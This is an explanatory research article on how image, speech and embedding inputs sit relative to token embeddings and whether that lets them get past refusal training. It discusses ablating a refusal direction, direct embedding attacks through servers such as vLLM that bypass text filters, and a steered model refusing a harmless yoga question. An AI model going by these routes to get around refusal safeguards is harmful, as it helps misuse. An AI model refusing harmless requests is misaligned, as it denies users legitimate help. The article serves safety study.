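# Inputs off the token manifold and how they get around refusal training

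## How text, images and sound enter a language model, and where refusal is learned

A large language model computes on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers, so anything it reads must first become a sequence of vectors. The model stores one vector for each item in a fixed vocabulary, and text can only become a sequence of these stored vectors. Images and sound enter as vectors that need not match any stored one, and a programmer with enough access can give the model any vectors at all. Researchers often describe such inputs as lying off the "token manifold", a loose name for the region of input space that text occupies.

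The distinction matters for safety because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and for the early models that accepted images, they did this training on text. When a picture was attached, some of those models answered harmful requests that they would have refused as text alone. A popular and plausible explanation is that refusal training didn't cover the part of the input space that images occupy, but this combines several claims that each need their own evidence.

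### From characters to the first layer

A program called a tokenizer splits a request such as "How do I pick a lock?" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (probably seven here, counting the question mark), and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The model uses that number to look up a row, called the token's embedding, in a table it learned during training. In Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, each row holds 2,560 numbers. Some designs also multiply the row by a constant, so *Are All Models Multimodal?* (Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues, 2026) defines the vector that enters the model as the table row times this scale. The scale is about 50 in Gemma 3 and exactly 1 in the Qwen models from Alibaba.

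The seven token embeddings, along with a few more for the markers that chat software puts around a user's message, go into the first layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard description of what happens next. The state at each position starts out equal to the token's embedding. Each layer then adds the output of attention, which brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and the output of a small network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into probabilities for the next token. The embedding of "lock" is therefore the same in every sentence, but a few layers up, the state at its position also depends on all the tokens before it.

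No step after the look-up checks that a vector came from the table. A vector that matches no row goes through the same multiplications as one that does. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, a page about vLLM, an open-source program for running models, describes the look-up as the traditional route and adds that a model can process other vectors too. An input vector that is free to take any value is usually called a soft token.

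### How a picture becomes soft tokens

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, a clear example of the design. LLaVA uses a small projector to connect an image encoder (CLIP, which had already learned to match pictures with captions) to a language model (Vicuna). The encoder turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors, *Z*. The language model can't use these vectors directly, and they may not be the same length as its token embeddings. The projector, a single matrix *W* in the first LLaVA, converts them by computing *H* = *W* · *Z*. Each vector in *H* is as long as a token embedding, and the language model receives these soft tokens in the same sequence as the words, before or after the question.

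LLaVA-1.5, the successor that appears in many safety studies, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network. *Comparison Visual Instruction Tuning* (2024) lists its other parts as Vicuna 1.5 (a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 2) and a CLIP encoder that splits 336 × 336 pixel pictures into patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each picture becomes 24 × 24 patches and takes up 576 positions, compared with seven for the lock question.

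Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they froze the weights of the encoder and the language model and trained only the projector. They used 595,000 captioned pictures and trained the projector to make the language model more likely to produce the right caption. They compare this to training a visual tokenizer, which is only partly accurate. A tokenizer can return only items from its vocabulary, but this objective has no term that pulls the projector's output towards token embeddings, so the output can stay far from all of them if it makes the right caption likely.

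In the second stage, training updated the projector and the language model together while the encoder stayed frozen. The chatbot version was trained on 158,000 examples: 58,000 conversations about pictures, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that required reasoning. A text-only GPT-4 wrote them from captions and the coordinates of objects in the pictures.

Sound can enter in the same way. Kielian and colleagues built a very simple version in which a speech encoder divides a recording into short frames and one matrix, with a normalization step on either side, maps each frame to one soft token. They froze both the encoder and the language model. With the encoder of OpenAI's Whisper-Small feeding Gemma-3-4B-IT, the system got 2.98% of words wrong on clean read speech, against 4.05% for Whisper's own decoder. The comparison slightly favors the new system, because its matrix was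 trained on the same collection of recordings and Whisper's decoder had no such extra training. A language model can evidently extract precise content from kinds of soft tokens that were absent from its training.

Newer models are often trained on images much earlier. Google included images in Gemma 3's own training, with an encoder's output in place of token embeddings. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes that model as natively multimodal. In a model like Gemma 3, image vectors still take the same input positions as words, but the language model has had far more training on them than Vicuna had.

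### Where a model learns to refuse

A language model trained only to predict text has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add one by fine-tuning the model on instructions and dialogue. Some of this data pairs harmful requests with refusals, or gives several answers to one request with human judgments of which is better. Training on it makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests. Since nobody can write down every harmful request, developers rely on the model to generalize from the examples. If the examples are all text, the model has been trained to refuse only on inputs that consist of rows from the embedding table.

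Early vision-language models combined an image encoder with a chat model that had already been through safety training. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes the language model's safety alignment as degrading once the encoder is attached. LLaVA's training suggests a possible reason. Liu and colleagues do not describe any of its 158,000 examples as safety data; the examples teach the model to describe, converse and reason. LLaVA therefore most likely learned from text whatever refusing it did in response to pictures. However, the second stage of training also changed the language model's weights on a large set of examples in which the right response was always to help. That alone might have weakened its refusals, regardless of where the image vectors lay.

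It is hard to tell from outside how far this history applies to current models. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) describes the safety work on the image-reading version of GPT-4 as building on the work already done for GPT-4. The company's recent documents give more information about testing than about training. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of three models on disallowed requests that combined text and images. The models scored between 0.966 and 0.999 in the four categories tested, where 1 would mean no unsafe output. OpenAI's separate forecast of how often GPT-5.6 would break the rules in real use left out conversations with images. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months later, reports a general improvement on the same type of image test. Neither 2026 card mentions image data in its account of training.

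Google has disclosed a bit more. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, the later stages of training included multimodal instructions with responses, as well as human preference data. Refusal training normally happens in this phase, so images were present for it, although a set of multimodal instructions can contain very few refusals. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* includes a separate automated safety test for image inputs. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. The claim that refusal is inherited from text training is therefore well grounded for LLaVA and its relatives, but it is a guess, and perhaps outdated, for the models most people use today.

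### The refusal signal

Researchers can also look for refusal inside the network, before the model has written a word. The method most of them use goes back to Arditi and colleagues, who worked with 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its internal state at the marker tokens that follow the instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

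*r* = mean state (harmful) − mean state (harmless)

This gives one candidate vector for each layer and marker position. They kept the candidate, *r*, that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions. They then erased this direction by removing the component along *r* from every internal state *x*, so that *x* becomes *x* − (*r̂* · *x*) *r̂*, where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length one. Models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests now answered many of them. Adding *r* at a single layer instead made models refuse harmless requests. One Gemma model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

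A direction of this kind, or a score computed from it, serves as a refusal signal, which indicates whether the model is about to refuse. Later work suggests that this signal is a useful gauge but probably not the whole mechanism. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two earlier findings. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a signal for refusing from one for recognizing harm, so a model can recognize a request as harmful and still answer it. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal and finds a distinct direction for each, though steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

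Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction using text alone, but it seems to remain meaningful when a picture is present. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences* (2026) examined 15 cases, and in all of them a refusal direction derived from text partly shared an axis with the internal change that a harmless image causes. Researchers read the refusal signal inside the network, at positions after the request, whereas "off the token manifold" describes vectors at the network's input. An unusual input vector might disturb the signal further on, or the layers in between might absorb its effect.

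### Three claims that often travel together

*ETA* (2024), which proposes a defence for vision-language models, summarises the popular explanation. According to this explanation, image embeddings are continuous and deviate from text embeddings, and this continuity is a significant factor in bypassing safety mechanisms. *GuardAlign* (2026) repeats the explanation and credits earlier work. It helps to separate the explanation into parts and name them.

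The position claim is that image, sound and directly supplied vectors lie outside the region that text occupies. Given a definition of "outside", anyone with the model's weights can check this geometric claim without sending the model a harmful request.

Researchers can test the claim that models refuse less reliably on inputs off the token manifold by giving a model the same requests with and without such inputs and counting refusals. Results can differ between models. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* that even a blank image makes some models refuse more and others less.

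The causal claim is that attacks work because of where the vectors lie. It could be false even if the position claim and the refusal claim were both true, because a picture differs from a sentence in more than position. A picture also makes the input longer and carries content of its own, and in models like LLaVA it goes to a language model whose weights image training has changed. To isolate position, an experiment would have to move the vectors without changing their meaning. The evidence in *ETA* comes from a rough version of this experiment, which replaced each image vector with the most similar token embedding before the model answered. But the replacement also discards much of the picture, so a safer answer could come from the lost content as easily as from the new position.

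### Who can supply which inputs

Anyone using a chatbot that accepts pictures or recordings can put soft tokens into it. Zhang and colleagues assume a user who controls the text and the attached image but can't see the model's weights or output probabilities. The encoder and projector convert the image's pixels into soft tokens, so this user can only enter soft tokens that some picture produces. Someone who also has a copy of the encoder and projector can calculate a picture's soft tokens before sending it.

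In a direct embedding attack, a person who has downloaded a model's weights skips the encoder and writes any numbers they like into the input. That person can also edit the weights. Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of open models so that the models could no longer represent the refusal direction. They then measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers, using a separate model as judge. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the rate rose from 0% to 22.6% with the model's default system prompt, and to 79.9% without it. When the weights are open, an attack through the input vectors is therefore mainly interesting for what it reveals about refusal training, because the attacker could have removed the refusals anyway.

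Servers that accept vectors from outside, such as vLLM, fall between these two cases. vLLM's current documentation describes requests that carry a table of numbers, one row per position, in place of text or mixed with it. The feature is off unless the operator enables it when starting the server. An older version accepted such input only through the plain text-completion interface, which requires the sender to supply the whole prompt as vectors, including the turn markers and system prompt. The current version also accepts it inside chat messages, where the server adds the usual turn markers. The developers tell operators to enable the option only for trusted users because vectors of the wrong shape may crash the program, but they do not mention refusal.

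vLLM has a separate switch for ready-made image and sound embeddings, as NVIDIA's *vLLM Multimodal* notes. Operators have ordinary reasons to want features like these. NVIDIA's *Prompt Embeddings*, the guide to a similar option in the company's own server software, recommends it for storing embeddings that many requests share, and for privacy, since a customer can convert sensitive text to vectors before it leaves the building. The same arrangement leaves a filter that screens incoming text with nothing to read.

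## What it means for an input to be off the token manifold

Whether images, sound and directly supplied vectors lie outside the region that text occupies depends on what "outside" means. In the strictest sense, any vector that doesn't exactly match a token's embedding is outside, which includes almost every vector. *Mapping the semantic void* (mwatkins, 2023) examines the embeddings of GPT-J, an open model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, each embedded as a list of 4,096 numbers. Text can therefore put only 50,257 different vectors at any one position. Even if each of the 4,096 numbers could take only two values, there would be 2^4096 possible vectors, a number with 1,234 digits. By the strict definition, a vector that differs from the embedding of "lock" by a rounding error is off the token manifold, although the model would almost certainly respond to it as it does to "lock". A useful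 definition has to measure the degree to which a vector is off the manifold, and the common definitions give different results.

### Four tokens in a plane

A vocabulary of four tokens, each represented by two numbers, is enough to show the disagreement. The tokens are at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the three inputs to compare are (0.8, 0.1), (0.4, 0.4) and (3, 0.1).

The simplest measure is the straight-line distance from an input *x* to the closest token embedding *e*:

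distance(*x*) = min ‖*x* − *e*‖, over all tokens

The input (0.8, 0.1) is 0.22 away from its nearest token, (1, 0), and (3, 0.1) is 2.00 away from the same token. The input (0.4, 0.4) is 0.72 away from its two nearest tokens. In *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025) average the square of the distance to the nearest token over a set of soft tokens to judge how well the nearest tokens can stand in for them.

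Nearest-token cosine compares directions instead:

cosine(*x*) = max (*x* · *e*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*e*‖), over all tokens

The cosine similarity between an input and its best-matching token equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at a right angle. By this measure, (3, 0.1) is the closest of the three inputs, at 0.999, because cosine doesn't depend on length. Researchers therefore often report length separately, as a multiple of the average token's length.

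The tokens also divide the plane into regions called Voronoi cells. A token's cell contains all the points at least as close to it as to any other token. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) writes the cell of token *k* as the set of points *x* for which ‖*x* − *e*ₖ‖² ≤ ‖*x* − *e*ⱼ‖² for every token *j*. With these four tokens, the cells are four wedges that meet at the origin. Both (0.8, 0.1) and (3, 0.1) are in the wedge of (1, 0), which extends to infinity. Since the wedges cover the whole plane, every input is in some cell. The cell shows which token the input would be rounded to, but not how far away that token is.

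The convex hull of the token embeddings, which is the set of all their weighted averages, does have an outside. *Stolen Probability* (2020) uses the hull to show that a language model that scores words by dot product can never confidently predict a word whose embedding lies in the interior. In the four-token example, the hull is the diamond with the tokens at its corners. It includes (0.4, 0.4), which is a mixture of 45% each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) and 5% each of the other two tokens.

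Finally, one can fit a probability distribution to the tokens and compute the density at the input. A normal distribution fitted to these four tokens is centered at (0, 0) and has a variance of one half in each coordinate, so the density is proportional to exp(−‖*x*‖²).

| Input | Distance | Cosine | Length | Convex hull | Voronoi cell | Density, relative to a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
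| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.22 | 0.992 | 0.81 | inside | (1, 0) | 1.4 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.72 | 0.707 | 0.57 | inside | border of (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2.0 |
| (3, 0.1) | 2.00 | 0.999 | 3.00 | outside | (1, 0) | 0.0003 |

Of the three inputs, (0.8, 0.1) ranks first on distance, (3, 0.1) on cosine, and (0.4, 0.4) on density, where its score is twice that of an actual token.

Researchers also find the directions along which the tokens have most of their length and compute the share of an input's squared length that lies along them. This separates some inputs that have the same nearest-token cosine. Suppose every vector gets a third coordinate, which is zero for all four tokens. The inputs (1, 0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4, 0) both have a nearest-token cosine of 0.707, but the first has half of its squared length in the third direction, which no token uses, while the second has none there.

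### The same measures in real models

Distances and lengths are hard to interpret without knowing how long a model's token embeddings typically are. Kielian and colleagues found that the average length in six models ranged from 1.03 in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 80.7 in Gemma-2-2B. A distance of 2 is therefore about twice the average token length in the Qwen model but only 2.5% of it in the Gemma model.

Cosines also have to be compared with a baseline. In the models that Kielian and colleagues measured, the median token had a cosine of only 0.55 to 0.63 with its nearest neighbor, so a soft token at 0.6 is about as close to the vocabulary as a typical token is to its nearest neighbor. The average cosine between two tokens also varies a lot between models. It is 0.13 in Gemma-2-2B but must be much higher in GPT-J, where mwatkins found that the token embeddings have a length of about 2 and their mean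 has a length of 1.718. The average dot product of two tokens equals the squared length of the mean, or 2.95, and dividing by 2 × 2 gives an average cosine of about 0.74. A nearest-token cosine of 0.7 would therefore be high in Gemma-2-2B but very low in GPT-J.

*Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that a common design divides the internal state by its magnitude before each attention step or small network, which makes the model less sensitive to an input's length while keeping its direction. Length can still be decisive, as an experiment by Kielian and colleagues shows. They overwrote the embeddings of 82,663 tokens in Gemma-3-4B-IT with embeddings from Qwen3-4B, after fitting a linear map between the two vocabularies. With the new vectors scaled to Gemma's usual token length, the model scored 77.48% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical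 reasoning, compared with 78.73% before the swap. With the same directions scaled to length one, about 2% of the usual length, its score fell to chance. A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to the undivided state, so the layers' outputs quickly outweigh a very short input.

The same study shows that a vector can have the right nearest token and still fail to work as that token, which is a reason to be careful with Voronoi cells. Kielian and colleagues also tried a map that could only rotate the Qwen embeddings. They tested both maps on tokens left out of the fitting, and the nearest of these was the right one 97.80% of the time for the unrestricted map and 97.59% for the rotation. With the mapped vectors set to the correct length, the model using the unrestricted map scored 77.48% and the one using the rotation scored 53.86%, where guessing gives 50%. The rotation probably did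 worse partly because it can't reproduce the mean that Gemma's embeddings share, since a version that added this mean and recentered each vector reached 64.47%.

A high cosine to the nearest token doesn't guarantee that a model can interpret the input either. Some of the speech vectors in the study were passed through a map fitted on vocabulary tokens, and their median nearest-token cosines, 0.42 to 0.63, overlapped with those of real tokens. The receiving models could not transcribe these vectors, though they could transcribe speech vectors much further from any token.

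The convex hull has a different problem, which doesn't show up in two dimensions. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiments that above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the hull of the existing ones. If being on the manifold meant being inside the hull, even a new token drawn in the same way as the rest of the vocabulary would nearly always count as off the manifold.

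The hull also contains points that are unlike any token. *Residual Context Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes soft tokens that are sums of token embeddings weighted by probabilities, so they always lie inside the hull. But if *k* token embeddings are orthogonal and equally long, their average is only 1/√*k* as long as each of them and has a cosine similarity of 1/√*k* with each. For 100 tokens, both values are 0.1. A model may still be able to use such a vector. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) found that language models assign meaning to points between token embeddings, even when those points match no well-defined concept.

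A real vocabulary usually has many more tokens than dimensions, so its embeddings can extend to some degree in every direction. Kielian and colleagues ranked the 2,304 directions of Gemma-2-2B's input space by how much of the tokens' squared length lay along each one. Tokens held out of the ranking had 27.9% of their squared length along the top 64 directions, compared with the 2.8% expected from an even spread. They also had 26.5% along the lower-ranked half, so the tokens are concentrated along some directions but not confined to them.

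### How small changes add up

With thousands of dimensions, a change that is tiny in every coordinate can be large overall. Suppose someone adds independent random noise of typical size σ to each of *d* coordinates. The squared length of the noise is a sum of *d* terms that average σ², so the length is close to σ√*d*. When *d* is 4,096, this is 64σ, give or take about 0.7σ.

GPT-J's token embeddings have a length of about 2, so random noise of only 0.031 per coordinate is as long as the embedding it is added to. The noise is also nearly perpendicular to the embedding. The resulting vector is therefore about 2 away from the original and has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with it.

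However, the noise usually won't change which token is nearest. To enter another token's cell, the vector has to move more than halfway towards that token, and although the noise has a total length of about 64σ, its typical size along any single line is only σ. Two typical GPT-J tokens are about 1.4 apart (each is about 1 from the mean, in unrelated directions), so the vector would have to move about 0.7, or more than 22σ, towards the other token. Even across all 50,257 tokens, the largest such movement should be only about 5σ. A vector can therefore be far from its original token by both distance and cosine and still be well inside that token's cell, unless the token has an unusually close neighbor.

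Deliberate changes differ because an attacker can make them add up in a direction the model is sensitive to, even without leaving the original tokens' cells. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that successful embedding-space attacks left the vectors' lengths almost unchanged and their cosines with the original embeddings very close to 1. A change that is small by these measures can therefore still be harmful.

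In high dimensions, the distances from any fixed point to samples from a normal distribution cluster around one value. This also explains a pattern mwatkins found in GPT-J's tokens. Nearly all of them lie in a thin shell about 2 from the origin and in another about 1 from their mean, and mwatkins pictured them as filling a ring where the two shells meet. Commenters on the post pointed out that a single normal distribution centered away from the origin would produce both shells, without any special structure in the vocabulary. mwatkins accepted this and added a note to the post.

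These shells make likelihood a misleading measure. A normal distribution is densest at its center, but in 4,096 dimensions almost none of its samples are near the center. The density at the center is about e^2048 times the density at a typical sample, compared with a factor of e for the four tokens in the plane. An input near the mean embedding would therefore score as far more likely than any ordinary token. A better test would be whether an input's likelihood falls within the usual range for tokens, with values above that range also counted as off the manifold.

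mwatkins also gave GPT-J random vectors at various distances from the mean embedding and asked for definitions, as though each vector were a word. The answers fell into a small number of themes that changed with distance, and one of these themes was membership of a group. But GPT-J also gave "a person who is a member of a group" when the prompt left the word blank. A fluent definition may thus be only what the model writes when it gets nothing useful from the vector.

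### Whether the tokens lie on a manifold

In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere, like the surface of a ball. A vocabulary is a finite set of points, and a sufficiently crumpled surface can pass through any finite set, so the meaningful test is whether the tokens look like samples from a smooth surface that bends gently.

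In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) test whether the embeddings around a token form a manifold. They draw a ball around the token and count the tokens inside it as the ball grows. If the tokens are spread over a surface with *k* dimensions, the count should grow in proportion to *r*^*k*, where *r* is the radius, which gives a straight line with slope *k* on logarithmic scales. On a gently curved manifold, the slope should stay the same until the ball is large enough for the curvature to affect the count. The test rejects the manifold hypothesis at that token if the slope changes before then, at a significance level of 0.001.

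They also test a looser structure called a fibre bundle, which can have different numbers of dimensions at different scales. A narrow strip of paper is an example. As a small disc on the strip grows, it covers more paper in both directions, but once it is wider than the strip, it covers more only along the length, so the slope drops from 2 to 1. In a fibre bundle the slope can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise, so a significant rise is evidence against even this looser structure.

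The preprint gives results for four open models:

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Rejected the manifold | Rejected the fibre bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

The test rejected the manifold hypothesis for only about one token in a thousand. Without a correction for the number of tests, chance alone would produce roughly that many false alarms (about 50 for GPT-2). The preprint describes its p-values as accounting for multiple testing, and the individual rejections depend heavily on that correction. The overall conclusion that the whole set of tokens is not a manifold of the kind tested is safer, because a single irregular point is enough to establish it. In all four models, the smallest p-value stays below 1% even when multiplied by the size of the vocabulary, which is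 a harsh correction.

The estimated number of dimensions also varies widely between tokens, which is further evidence against a single smooth surface. At small radii, the median estimate for Mistral-7B was 48, but a quarter of its tokens had 9 or fewer and another quarter had 220 or more. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found a range of dimensions using a different measure. Tokens with fewer dimensions around them often belonged to clusters with related meanings.

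A rejection could mean that the surface has a corner or changes dimension at that token, or only that it bends more sharply than the test assumes. Robinson and colleagues had to estimate the permitted curvature by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens. The test also doesn't identify what structure the tokens have instead, and a token that passes could still be in an irregular place. The researchers predict that prompts with irregular tokens will get less stable responses, but this prediction comes from a theorem about typical networks, and their experiments examined only the embeddings. They didn't test any image or sound vectors.

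Most later work makes weaker assumptions. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites these findings and assumes only that the embeddings in a small neighborhood lie near a manifold or a few manifolds joined together. *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) found something similar in a game-playing model, whose embeddings formed pieces of different dimensions.

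Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, accepts the negative result for the input and looks for a manifold in the layers above it. In six models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the internal states occupied 1–3% of the available dimensions, and their curvature was consistent with a smooth surface. If that is right, "manifold" describes a model's internal states better than its input vectors. There is no established surface at the input to measure from, so input vectors can only be compared with the tokens themselves.

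### Single vectors and whole sequences

All the measures so far apply to one vector at a time, but a model's input is a sequence of vectors. The lock question is seven tokens long, and there are about 8 × 10³² possible strings of seven GPT-J tokens. Nearly all are nonsense that no one has ever written, yet every vector in them is a token embedding, with a distance of zero and a cosine of 1.

Patel and colleagues give some harmless examples. They used reinforcement learning to search for strings of tokens that would help a small model sort film reviews into positive and negative. One result was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", which gave an accuracy of 81%. To measure how unnatural such strings are, they use perplexity, which they compute with a second language model:

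perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Here *L* is the number of tokens in the string and *p* is the probability that the second model gives to each token, given the ones before it. Ordinary sentences have lower perplexity than jumbled ones.

Perplexity is hard to apply to soft tokens because a language model assigns probabilities only to items in its vocabulary. One can first round each soft token to its nearest token, but this may produce a very different input. Patel and colleagues note that rounding soft tokens trained for a task produces gibberish and removes the gain in performance. Averaging a distance over the sequence avoids the rounding but can hide an outlier. In an input of 576 vectors, a single distant vector adds only 1/576 of its distance to the average.

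An input can therefore be unfamiliar to a model without being off the token manifold. If burying a harmful request in a strange string of ordinary tokens gets a model to answer it, the positions of the individual vectors can't be the reason. Conversely, a sequence that contains image vectors may be familiar to a model trained on images, such as Gemma 3, however far those vectors are from any token embedding.

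## Where image and speech inputs land among token embeddings

Image and speech vectors can lie far from every token embedding by most of these measures, but a language model can still use them well. The most detailed measurements are for speech.

### Speech vectors

Kielian and colleagues passed 200 recordings of people reading aloud through their single-matrix speech adapters and compared the resulting soft tokens with 10,000 vocabulary tokens. In each adapter's own language model, the median soft token had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.14 with its nearest token embedding, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 between a typical token and its nearest neighbor.

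Even cosines of 0.11 to 0.14 overstate how much speech vectors resemble token embeddings, because with enough tokens, any vector will slightly resemble one of them. Gemma-2-2B's embeddings have 2,304 dimensions, so the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. The largest of 164,000 such cosines should be about 4.5 times that, or 0.09. Speech vectors are therefore only slightly closer to the nearest token embedding than random vectors would be.

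The researchers studied Gemma-2-2B most closely, comparing 163,983 of its tokens with 12,000 soft tokens from four adapters. The last column below gives the values to expect from random directions:

| Measure in Gemma-2-2B | Tokens | Speech soft tokens | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median nearest-token cosine | 0.63 | 0.12–0.14 | about 0.09 |
| Average cosine with a token | 0.13 | 0.01–0.03 | 0 |
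| Squared length along the tokens' top 64 directions | 27.9% | 5.4–7.2% | 2.8% |
| Squared length along the lower-ranked half | 26.5% | 48.1–48.8% | 50% |

The speech vectors are spread almost evenly over directions in which the token embeddings are spread unevenly. The features that distinguish one token from another are also nearly absent from speech. The two directions along which tokens vary most account for 5.0% of the variation among tokens but at most 0.17% among one adapter's soft tokens.

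The speech vectors don't form a single group either. Two of the adapters used Whisper's encoder and two used another speech encoder, Moonshine. On average, at most 0.37% of a Whisper soft token's ten nearest neighbors were Moonshine soft tokens, although both encoders had processed the same recordings. Inputs off the token manifold therefore lie in several separate places, even within one model.

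Vector length varies more between models. The adapters began training with outputs as long as the average token. In the two Gemma models the outputs stayed near that length, at 1.02 to 1.12 times the average, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B they grew to 12.7 to 12.9 times. Those long vectors worked well. A version of the Qwen adapter that fixed the length at one, almost exactly the length of a Qwen token, got 5.61% of words wrong on clean speech, compared with 4.30% for a version that learned its own length. Each version also applied its length rule to the encoder's output, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the soft tokens' length. A filter that checked only for unusual length would catch this kind of speech input in Qwen2.5 but miss it in Gemma.

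### Moving speech vectors closer to the tokens

Kielian and colleagues wanted to reuse a speech adapter with a second language model, but their experiment also bears on whether a model understands speech better when the speech vectors are closer to its token embeddings. They sent the output of an adapter trained for Gemma-2-2B into Gemma-3-4B through a bridge, a linear map from one model's input space to the other's. They fitted some bridges on pairs of token embeddings, so that the vector for "lock" in the first model would land near the vector for "lock" in the second. They trained others on written text or on the adapter's own speech vectors.

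The table compares four routes for feeding the same Whisper recordings into Gemma-3-4B. For each route, it gives the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors to the nearest of 5,000 sampled token embeddings and to the vector that an adapter trained directly for Gemma-3-4B produces for the same moment of sound. For comparison, real tokens in the sample have a median cosine similarity of 0.27 to their nearest neighbor.

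| Route | Cosine with nearest token | Cosine with the direct adapter's vector | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained directly for Gemma-3-4B | at most 0.16 | – | 2.98% |
| Bridge trained on the speech vectors | at most 0.16 | 0.55 | 3.22% |
| Bridge fitted on token embeddings | 0.24 (median) | 0.08 | 273% |
| Bridge trained on written transcripts | 0.10 (median) | 0.11 | 375% |

The error rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words that the model adds. The bridge fitted on tokens produced vectors about as close to the vocabulary as real tokens are to each other, but the model could not transcribe them. These vectors had 57.9% of their squared length along the 64 directions that Gemma-3-4B's tokens use most, compared with 13.8% for real tokens. The two successful routes left the vectors far from every token and fairly close to each other.

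The failure also occurred with other pairs of models. Across four pairs, Kielian and colleagues tried 113 combinations of an adapter and a bridge that had never been fitted on speech. Almost none of the 628,167 transcriptions had an error rate below 50%.

These results show that a vector can be far from the token embeddings and still carry meaning, because its meaning depends on what the later layers do with it. Training an adapter amounts to searching the whole input space for vectors that make the language model write the right words. In these models, the search found vectors far from the token embeddings that let the model tell thousands of spoken words apart. Prior training on images can't fully explain this, because the approach also worked in two text-only models. With Whisper's encoder, Gemma-2-2B got 3.24% of words wrong and Qwen2.5-1.5B got 4.33%.

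Most vectors that are equally far from the vocabulary are probably useless, however. In one control, the researchers trained bridges on transcripts after adding random noise to the text vectors. Even when the noise made these vectors as dissimilar to the tokens as speech is, the bridges failed on speech, with error rates of about 100% or more. Bridges trained on one encoder's speech vectors also failed completely on the other encoder's in most cases. A bridge trained on both handled both, with 3.09% of words wrong for Whisper and 4.27% for Moonshine. A bridge is a single linear map, with far less capacity to generalize than the network that learns to refuse, so these failures don't show that refusal training must fail on any type of input it hasn't covered.

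The experiment also can't show that being close to tokens does any harm, because the bridge fitted on tokens moved the vectors and probably also scrambled their content, since it had been fitted on inputs quite unlike speech. Kielian and colleagues caution that their maps of the input space show where vectors lie but don't by themselves explain why a bridge fails. They also trained each adapter and bridge only once, on read English speech, and used language models of at most 4 billion parameters.

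### Image vectors in a much larger model

The clearest recent measurements for images come from a model nearly 200 times that size. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion parameters. They left both unchanged and trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters. The system scored 56.8% on MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about pictures from many academic subjects, and 42.3% on the same questions without the pictures.

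The highest cosine between each image vector at the input and any token embedding averaged 0.059 across image vectors, after subtracting the average embedding from both. Random vectors of the same lengths gave 0.057, so by this measure the image vectors were about as close to individual tokens as random vectors were. The average image vector was also nearly at a right angle to the average text vector, with a cosine of 0.02.

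The cosine between the two averages then rose as the vectors passed through the model, reaching 0.46 by layer 12 and 0.91 by layer 77, the last, across 18 photographs. Two groups can have averages this similar and still be easy to separate. Suppose the image vectors in some layer are clustered tightly around (10, 1) and the text vectors around (10, −1). The cosine between the averages is 99/101, or 0.98, because both groups share a large first coordinate, but the sign of the second coordinate still separates them perfectly. Lee and colleagues plotted both kinds of vectors and found that the groups overlapped a little at the last layer but remained largely separable.

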